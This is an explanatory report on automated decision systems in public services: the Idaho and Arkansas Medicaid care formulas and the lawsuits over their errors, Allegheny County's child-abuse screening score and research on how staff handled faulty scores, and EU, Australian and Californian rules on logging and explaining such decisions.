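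The court also rejected three successive versions of the notice that told clients about their budgets. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes Winmill's 2014 complaint that one version offered only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget". (The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the clients.) The state's third version was better, but it used a single tick box for changes the assessor had "observed" and changes the assessor had "verified" from some other source. Winmill proposed separate boxes, with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change. Such a notice would have shown Ruth's family that "independent on stairs" came from an old note. Idaho's clients won these rulings under the Constitution, without a statutory right to explanation like the European Union's.

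A partial settlement gave clients and the public access to the formulas. The resulting *Declaratory judgment* covers past, present and future versions, along with the software, the data and the instructions to assessors. Past versions matter because a budget can fall when either the client's answers or the formula changes, and separating the two effects requires the old formula. For example, the budget of a client known as A.L. fell from about $42,000 to $34,000. Suppose the old formula would have given her $41,000 based on her new answers. Then $1,000 of the cut would be due to her answers and $7,000 to the new formula. She could dispute the first part with a doctor's letter, but she would have to challenge the formula itself to dispute the second.

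### Ethel Jacobs's eleven hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care each client needed. Under the new system, a nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a program then placed the client in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) reports that only about 60 items affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a few items meant dozens fewer hours a month. *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, says the state's human services department admitted losing the data it had used to set each group's hours.

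Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. The program cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. She was among the 47% of clients who lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours to 32 although her condition had not improved. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, told Lecher that nurses blamed the computer for the cuts. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

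Jacobs's case reached trial in October 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the system, whether he could take a client's assessment and sort it into a group himself. Fries worked through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and said the department would restore her hours.

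Lecher traces the error to the software supplier, which had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. A separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The supplier's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was an error but said the company had believed it was using the right version. Fries later reported that the diabetes omission had harmed about 19% of clients but denied that it was an "error", arguing that New York used the same version and that the choice between the two was marginal. Both versions may well be defensible, but a state has to know which one it has adopted and which one its supplier is running. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the problems with both conditions were discovered only during the litigation, after a careful examination of the code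 and its documentation.

Jacobs won less than the Idaho clients did. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on her notice claim but for the state on her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards. The department had to explain its cuts but could keep the formula.

Seven other clients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, a city council member with cerebral palsy, sued in state court in January 2017. They said the program had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) describes clients who sat in their own waste and went without meals. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. In May 2018 the trial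 judge barred the department from using the formula for anyone before properly adopting it, because the department's public notice of the new rules had not referred to the nature and significance of the change.

### Records that would have exposed the error

Jacobs's son had no way to find the mistake when the department cut his mother's hours. With five records, he or a lawyer would have had a good chance of finding it that day.

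| Record | What it would have shown | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers entered | The nurse's scores and the diagnoses on file | Whether the program used them |
| Rule version | The version without diabetes | Whether Arkansas had meant to adopt it |
| Group assigned | Her group and its 35 hours | Why she was in that group |
| Answers that determined the group | The few items that decided the result, with diabetes not among them | Whether other items should have counted |
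| Change since the last assessment | Eleven hours lost, and whether her answers or the method had changed | Which method was right |

The rule version is the most useful of these if the state also publishes the version it has adopted, because anyone could then compare the two without understanding either. The list of deciding answers might have led her son to ask about a missing diagnosis, but only if he knew it was supposed to count.

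A log of inputs and outputs alone would not have revealed the wrong rule. In a simplified, hypothetical version, a person who needs full help with eating should get 35 hours, or 46 if they also have diabetes, but the supplier leaves out the diabetes rule. The log entry would accurately record "eating: full help; diabetes: yes; hours: 35". Running the same answers through the same software would give 35 again, so the result would look right. With thousands of entries, an analyst might notice that diabetes never made any difference, but would still have to know that it should. Fries could find the error because he had Jacobs's answers and knew how the system should sort them. Logs of risk scores, such as those for child abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have the same limitation.

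The state needed test cases to catch the cerebral palsy mistake, because software can carry the right version number and still contain a bug. An expert would work out by hand the correct groups for a set of imaginary clients, with at least one for each diagnosis in the rules. Staff would then run these clients through the software before its launch and after every update. Experts at AI Now's workshop thought that early testing of outputs could have limited some of the harm in the benefits cases.

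After the federal ruling, Arkansas began sending clients lists of the assessment items that had changed since the previous year. This was an improvement, but such a list can't show why a new method cut a client's hours. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, then lost them again once the department had corrected its notices and restarted the algorithm. Of the 196 appeals De Liban counted before the ruling, nine succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. Even so, in emails about the cerebral palsy error, some officials suggested that clients who hadn't appealed had given up their right to object. Another replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

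### The case for formulas

Arkansas officials said that letting nurses decide hours had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The clients replied that there was little evidence of this in the state, but the concern is reasonable. Two nurses may give similar people different hours, and nobody can look up the rule each nurse had in mind. A formula gives the same hours for the same answers. Its mistakes are also easier to trace once someone finds them, because the state can search for everyone with the same diagnosis.

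The nurse still has to score the answers. De Liban says people whose condition hadn't changed received wildly different scores from one assessment to the next, while Fries says studies suggest this rarely happens. One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. If one point can reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month, the nurse still has much influence over the result, but that influence is harder to see than when the nurse chose the hours.

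The states also argued that their limited budgets had to be divided somehow. But Fries's system sets only the proportions between groups, and officials choose how many hours each group gets. They could make that choice openly and publish its expected effects. De Liban found that Arkansas had not projected the size of its cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

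The cuts might not save much, either. Legal Aid's guide gives the department's estimates of total annual cost as $18,170 for a client at home and $50,100 for a person in an institution. The home care services alone average about $8,504 a year, so a 20% cut saves roughly $1,700 a client. If more than about one client in 20 moved into a nursing home as a result, the state and federal governments together would lose money. This calculation is rough because averages hide large differences between clients, but a department could have done it before changing the rules.

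Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and says officials didn't listen. A federal official later supported the state's position that nurses could not use discretion in setting hours. De Liban disputed this in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, saying the official's view ran counter to the federal agency's own practices. It would probably be better to have a formula propose a figure and allow a named staff member to depart from it if they give written reasons. Most clients would still get consistent treatment, and the reasons would form a record of where the formula fails.

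Switching off a formula can also hurt people. After the May 2018 ruling, Arkansas officials said they could not set hours for new clients or reassess existing ones until legislators approved new rules. By the end of August, the halt had affected more than 4,000 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban argued that the department could have gone back to nurses' judgement. A state that plans to automate such decisions should keep a manual method ready, with staff who know how to use it.

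### Idaho's replacement and the position in 2026

Idaho agreed in 2016 to build a new system, then chose another commercial assessment. Its publisher sold the manual on its website for $130 but would not let clients see it. Eppink told the Senate in May 2023 that the publisher had withdrawn rather than risk disclosure. Later that year, the ACLU of Idaho reported, a federal magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from clients throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic". In 2024 the court tried to speed things up by appointing a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case. In November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page still listed the state as having no fair replacement. The ACLU is a party to the dispute, but the court's appointment of a special master eight years after the settlement also suggests slow progress.

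Clients elsewhere may find it harder to bring such cases. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court limited patients' ability to sue under Medicaid law, as Roll Call reported in *Supreme Court clears way for Medicaid cut for Planned Parenthood* (2025). That case concerned the choice of a health care provider, and the ruling did not remove the constitutional right to due process on which Winmill relied. But Jacobs had sued under both the Constitution and the Medicaid Act. If lower courts apply the 2025 ruling to the Act's rules on notices and hearings, clients like her will have to rely on the Constitution alone.

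Lawsuits are also an expensive way to find a software error. Winmill awarded the Idaho lawyers $400,234 in fees in 2016, when the case was far from over. In Arkansas, Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for Jacobs's case and received half, partly because it had not won every claim, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

Axios reported in June 2026 that Medicaid and food aid would adopt stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and that states were handing some of the work to AI. Someone who reports slightly different incomes on two applications can lose benefits they are entitled to. If the notice gave both figures and their sources, that person could correct the mistake with a phone call.

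## Risk scores for child abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

The formulas in Idaho and Arkansas set a person's budget or hours directly. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, an algorithm gives child protection staff a risk score, and they decide whether to act on it. An investigator explaining one of these decisions needs to know the score and roughly how much it influenced the person who saw it. The county has kept unusually good records of the scores and opened them to outside researchers, but there is much less evidence of how staff weighed the scores.

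### From the phone call to the score

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the hotline about a child, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the tool to get a risk score. A supervisor reads the screener's report and recommendation along with the score, then decides whether the county will investigate. State law requires the county to investigate alleged physical or sexual abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, mostly of neglect, which the county can investigate or dismiss.

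Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The tool uses hundreds of data items about the people named in a report, including their past contact with child protection, jail and probation records, and use of public mental health services. In late 2018, the second version dropped welfare benefit records and added birth records.

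The score runs from 1 to 20. Each point covers a twentieth of the children in the historical data, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5% by predicted risk. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool, reports that fewer than half of the people with the highest score are removed from their homes, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

Screeners see a single number or label for the whole call. The first version showed the highest score given to any child. If one child scored 1 for another report and 15 for removal, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen would show 15. If any child's removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still dismiss the call, but had to document the reasons.

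For each call, the county's records included:

- an identifier for the call and for every child in it, so that researchers could follow repeated reports about one child;
- the values the software had read for each input at the time;
- the score and label that staff saw;
- the screener's report and recommendation;
- the final decision, with the supervisor's reasons for any override of a mandatory label;
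- later events, such as another report, the opening of a case or a move to foster care.

### When the screen showed the wrong number

For part of the tool's first years, a technical fault made some database queries return zero instead of the real value. For instance, the tool might calculate a score as if a parent had no history, even though that history was in the county's database. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. It would have been unethical to run this as an experiment by deliberately showing staff false scores.

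The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls with no displayed score, calls the county had to investigate by law, and calls about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 calls and 27,575 child records. For each call they had both the displayed score and the correct one, which they calculated afterwards from proper inputs.

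| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score deserved the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score deserved the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Staff saw the mandatory label | 66% |
| Staff saw the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Staff saw 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Staff saw 11 to 15 in other calls | About 30% |

The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more. After adoption, it investigated more calls from the top of the scale and fewer from the bottom and middle, so staff were paying some attention to the tool. But they did not simply obey it. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated those whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as the others.

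The results of the investigations support the staff's judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others. Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate overscored families only at the top of the scale, so an incorrect score of 13 may have led to unnecessary visits to some families.

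The correct score is the one the model should have displayed, and even that score can be wrong about a child's risk. The study also can't show that anyone noticed an error. Staff may have formed their own view from the allegation and the family's records, and given the score little weight when it didn't fit that view.

Staff investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to explain, because the rate for all such calls had risen from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, and a low score can't have caused staff to investigate more. Perhaps the calls affected by the fault were already more alarming, or perhaps large errors were too rare to reveal a difference. To check, researchers would need to know which earlier calls the fault would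 have affected, but nobody could reproduce the fault on old data.

This also shows why the county needed to store the displayed score when staff saw it. Suppose the screen showed 9 for a call that should have scored 18, and the supervisor dismissed it. If the county had kept only the recalculated score, the supervisor would appear to have dismissed a call that was shown as an 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues commend the county for disclosing the fault. The county told a reporter in 2022 that wrong scores had appeared for more than two years, longer than the period the study covers.

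De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped with faulty scores partly because they could still open the underlying records and had learned the job without a score. By July 2021, four of nine screeners whom researchers interviewed had never done the job without the tool, and one was unsure. The county has also replaced the model since then. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is good evidence that experienced staff can resist a faulty score, but newer staff with a newer model may not do as well.

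### Workers compared with the algorithm alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) uses the same records to compare staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy that removed staff from the decision. Under that policy, the county would have investigated every call with a corrected score of 15 or more and dismissed the rest.

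In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the original paper's entire analysis on new data files. Shortly before the original paper was presented at a conference, county employees had told the researchers that they had used the wrong data. A field meant to identify each child contained errors, and the county had a better marker for families with open cases. Switching to the new files reduced the number of records from 51,750 to 35,697.

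| Measure | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Staff before the tool: Black and white children investigated | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
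| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held on the corrected data, where the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 7.1 points under staff decisions. The accuracy result reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about whether staff or the tool was more accurate. The accuracy measure was also questionable because it counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

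The gap in investigation rates shrank only slightly in practice, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after, so staff mostly prevented an increase that a fully automatic policy would have caused. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool. That is true, but the comparison is still useful to any agency thinking of cutting staff and relying on the score alone. A gap in investigation rates doesn't by itself prove unfairness, since some groups of children may need more help.

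Studies disagree on whether the tool has reduced racial disparities. The developers' unpublished analysis found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. In a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because a score can be more skewed than the staff who read it and still lead them to treat low-risk families more alike.

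### What the interviews added

The records showed that staff disagreed with the score, but not why. In July 2021 the researchers visited the call centre, watched staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. One screener handled a call about a child who was already in custody. The family had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave a score of 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the call because the child was no longer in the home that would be investigated. In another call, a mother of four was accused of using drugs. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and there were concerns about their teeth.

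In the logs, the screener would appear to have rejected a score of 20 on the first call and ignored a score of 11 on the second, with no record of the good reasons for either decision.

Staff also said separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which can raise the score even when the child is in no new danger. Some staff deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, but most said narrowing the racial gap was a side effect of looking at the whole situation, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). One worker said a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with what was happening today.

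These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them three to five years after the decisions in the data, and by then they were using a different version of the tool. Thirteen people's descriptions of how they work now can't establish why colleagues dismissed particular calls in 2017.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman et al., 2022) describes pressures that staff would be unlikely to record in a file. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory labels. Some screeners and supervisors believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides and said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. Caseworkers who had to investigate high-scoring calls had complained that they could not see the score and wanted to know why they were visiting the family.

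### The missing record: how the worker weighed the score

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. While being observed, the same screener switched from dismissing a call to investigating it after seeing a high score, and said, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory threshold, so no rule required the switch. The screener was probably sincere in both statements, since people are often poor judges of what influences them.

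An investigator reading that file later would find a score and a recommendation to investigate. The investigator couldn't tell whether the screener followed the score or happened to agree with it, because the same two entries would appear if the screener had decided on an investigation before running the tool.

Allegheny County has required supervisors to write free-text reasons for overriding a mandatory label. The developers hoped this would prompt reflection and produce feedback on bad scores. Staff found it tedious. Many got no reply to their comments or were told why the score was right, and some stopped commenting. The requirement may also have discouraged overrides, because agreeing with the tool meant less typing.

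The rule requires reasons only from supervisors who reject a mandatory label, so a supervisor who follows a high score against their better judgement need not explain anything. Someone reviewing a needless and frightening investigation would most want that decision explained.

Extending the rule to every call would take the office only about nine hours a week if each written reason took two minutes. This estimate is based on Cheng and colleagues' original data, which covered 24,250 calls over about 93 weeks. The bigger worry is that staff would soon settle on phrases such as "score considered alongside all available information", which could be used for any decision without explaining it.

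The interviews show how staff felt about the text box but not what they typed in it, so they don't show how many reasons were stock phrases. The county could find out with a simple test, asking an experienced supervisor from elsewhere to match 20 shuffled reasons to their call reports. Guessing would get one right on average. If the supervisor matched only two or three, the reasons would be nearly worthless as records. A reason such as "father in jail, no contact with child" would probably be easy to match.

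Even a specific reason may not show what led to a decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence than interviews held years later. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and attended to very high or low ones. When a score differed from their decision, they said the algorithm relied on old data or did not account for context, and they rarely changed the decision. These explanations may be correct, but if a worker produces them after deciding, they only justify the decision, and a model's stated reasoning can have the same defect.

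The county would learn more by recording the screener's recommendation both before and after the score appears. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners as making a recommendation and then running the tool, while Kawakami and colleagues describe them as using the score to make it, so practice seems to have varied. Software could enforce the order by hiding the score until the screener had entered an initial recommendation, which would take a few seconds to enter. The county would then ask for a written reason only when the recommendation changed or a supervisor overrode a label.

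The screener who said "I have to recommend it" would have left a clear record of recommending dismissal, seeing a high score, and then recommending an investigation. The county could count how often this happened over a year. If screeners initially recommended dismissing 500 calls and changed their minds about 40 of them after seeing the score, the score probably influenced most of those changes, although some might be ordinary second thoughts.

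This method can also be skewed by screeners' expectations. They guess scores while researching a family and joke about betting on them, so expecting a 19 could influence their first recommendation. Staff also ran the tool more than once on the same call, leaving out a relative to see how much that person's history mattered. One supervisor watched a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs. A log that keeps only the last run would omit the earlier scores, so the county should save every run with a list of the people included.

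### Criticism from civil liberties groups and the county's replies

The ACLU's audit treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions that the public never debated. One is to label a whole household by its highest-scoring member. The audit gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the oldest child's score makes the household high risk. The audit found that 33% of Black households received the high-risk label under this policy, compared with 20% of other households. The county has assessed every child in a household since before it had the tool, and a worker visiting the family should probably look at all three, but that doesn't require hiding the individual scores from the screener.

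The audit also criticizes the use of features that families can't change, such as past jail or mental health records. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which worked on the analysis, says these features "offer no means of recourse". HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* adds that the tool could discriminate against parents with disabilities, because using county mental health services can raise a score. The US Department of Justice had also become concerned about this. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none by publication.

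Dalton answered similar criticism for the county by telling the Associated Press that workers shouldn't have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", and that the score is a check on their personal biases. Staff can override the score, and a different social worker carries out the investigation. Dalton also played down the score's effect on families in court, where lawyers on both sides present evidence. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, replied that the first decision matters most because contact with an investigator raises the chance that a child will be removed.

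### Whether families should see their scores

Allegheny County doesn't let parents or their lawyers know the family's score. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) quotes Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents, who said many people don't know the county uses the tool. Frank recalled a judge who demanded a family's score. The county resisted, saying it didn't want the number to influence the case.

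The tool predicts whether a judge will remove the child, so a judge who relied on the score would partly be following a forecast of their own decision. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the score out of evidence, but a weaker one for keeping it from the parents. They could receive the score and the data behind it without either side presenting it as proof of neglect.

Dalton's main objection was that parents might avoid services they need if they knew that using them could affect a score. This is a serious concern, especially for mental health and addiction treatment, but secrecy doesn't prevent the fear. Some of Frank's clients already suspected that the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and Frank couldn't tell them whether they were right. Openness might sometimes have reassured them. According to county documents quoted by Cheng and colleagues, receiving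 benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families. The current tool doesn't use benefit records.

Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, was torn about telling families about the tool because it is so complex. His staff might not have been able to explain it. The county publishes technical documents online but gave screeners little information because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. One screener asked the researchers how the tool worked.

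To challenge a score, a parent would need to know not only the number but also whose records the tool had used and what information it had taken from them. In one call, a screener thought the score was high because the tool had included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The mother could have pointed this out immediately. She might also have noticed a zero where her own history should have been, although parents have little reason to report errors in their favour.

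Some Colorado officials disagreed with Allegheny about sharing scores with families. In 2022 Larimer County was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool. One of its managers said it would be unethical not to share them. Douglas County said it would give scores to families who asked, but families can only ask if they know the scores exist. Just Tech reports that only two of 13 parents interviewed in New York knew that the city's child welfare agency used algorithms.

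If the county told every family about every call, a parent who learned of a dismissed report might guess who had made it and take revenge. The county could instead tell families once an investigation begins, when they already know that someone has reported them. It would show them the score and the people and records used to calculate it, leave out anything that identified the caller, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

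### The tool in 2026

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in current use. By 2023 the county had moved to a third version, which kept several of the design choices that the ACLU criticised. The page says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 description is more precise because it refers to a judge's removal order. Unless the model's target has changed, "harm" is misleading, because some children suffer harm that no court hears about and others enter foster care for reasons other than abuse. The page outlines how staff use the score and lists evaluations and an ethics review, but gives families no procedure for requesting their own scores.

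*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reported in July that a federal inquiry into concerns about disability, open since 2022, had produced no public findings. Its publisher is an advocacy outlet strongly opposed to these tools. The report also describes a new $6 million federal programme that offers up to ten child welfare agencies between $400,000 and $600,000 each to pilot predictive analytics, including for hotline calls. Agencies that win this money could store displayed scores and first recommendations from the first day, which would be far easier than reconstructing them after a fault.

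## Three laws on logging and disclosure: the European Union, Australia and California

An agency that buys a tool for scoring risk or taking notes can often decide which records to store and what to tell clients. Laws in the European Union, Australia and California now limit that choice. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and gives people a right to an explanation, but its rules for benefits and care don't start until December 2027. In Australia, many organisations must describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Since January 2026, California has required its police to label any report written with AI and to keep the first draft.

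None of these laws applies to Ruth's council in England. They are still worth comparing, because each would leave an investigator with different evidence.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

Most of the recording duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a council buys a care assessment tool, the supplier is the provider and the council is the deployer.

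Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool that recommended fewer hours of publicly funded home care would normally come under this entry. The list does not mention child protection. A score like Allegheny County's, which helps staff decide whether to investigate a family, is hard to fit under the entry on benefits and services.

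The Act also applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. Arkansas's program for setting hours of care would therefore probably fall outside the Act, and Australia's aged care algorithm might too. Both affected people's support more directly than a note-taker does.

Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that are on the list. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption is available for a system that:

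- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- looks for patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews its findings properly;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Most suppliers of AI note-takers will probably rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks. The Act's preamble gives file handling, including the processing of text and speech, as an example, which describes transcription quite well. The argument for exemption gets weaker as the software does more. A transcript leaves the worker to decide what matters, but in a summary the software has already made a first selection, and a draft assessment may contain the sentence that leads to someone losing their support. In Ruth's case, the summary left out her daughter's help on the stairs,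 and that omission arguably did materially influence the decision.

The supplier makes this classification itself before it sells the product, based on the product's intended purpose. At that point, it can't know that an assessor will copy an answer from a note five months later. The supplier must record its reasoning and give the record to the national authorities on request, but the Act gives clients no right to see it.

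Despite the exemption, a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their health or behaviour. A client's lawyer could argue that software profiles a client when it turns an hour of conversation into "independent on stairs". The supplier would answer that the software only condensed what the client said. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the courts have not had to choose between these readings.

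### What the logs must contain, and for how long

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those used for face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

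The Act has no such list for benefits and care. It doesn't expressly require the log to contain the prompt, the unedited output or the changes a worker made. A supplier could record the time of each run, the software version and any errors, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system. The supplier might be right, since Article 12 is mainly about finding faults in products. But that log would be little use in Ruth's case, where the investigator needs to see the sentence the software wrote.

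Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the council may control very few of the logs, so its contract should settle which ones each party keeps. The supplier's instructions must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

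Six months is twice the 90-day limit on transcripts in Dumfries and Galloway, but it is still short for care decisions. In Ruth's case, seven months passed between the home visit and her fall. A careful authority would read "suits the system's purpose" as requiring logs to be kept at least until the time for an appeal has run out, although the Act doesn't say so. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. An investigator who arrives after a year may therefore find a full description of how the system was meant to work but no record of what it did with a particular client's answers.

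Article 26 also contains the Act's main disclosure duty for this field. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. The duty does not apply if the supplier has classed its note-taker as exempt.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 allows a person to ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems in Annex III, including those a human makes with the system's help. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person has to request the explanation, which is easier if the deployer has told them about the system.

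EU data protection law already provides a narrower right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her.

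The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* distinguishes this from publishing the algorithm. A complicated formula would not satisfy the court, because most people couldn't use it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

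That suggestion suits care budgets well. A client could learn that she would have kept 20 hours a week if the form had recorded that she needs help getting out of bed. She would know straight away whether the answer was wrong and how many hours she had lost because of it. But this wouldn't show whether the rule itself was fair. Idaho's clients could see how much money the formula deducted for their age, but still needed experts to find out that the data behind it were poor.

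The court also dealt with trade secrets, the reason Idaho gave for withholding a spreadsheet. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority instead of simply refusing the client. The court or authority then weighs the two sides' interests, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

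The ruling's main weakness for human services is that the GDPR right concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while most agencies have a worker or manager approve the result. The same court's earlier judgment, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, helps somewhat. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. A client whose manager accepts nearly every suggested figure might base an argument on this. She would need to know how often the manager departs from the suggestion, which an agency could count if it logs overrides.

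### The start dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including new prohibited uses of AI, but the delay is the one that matters most for care and benefits.

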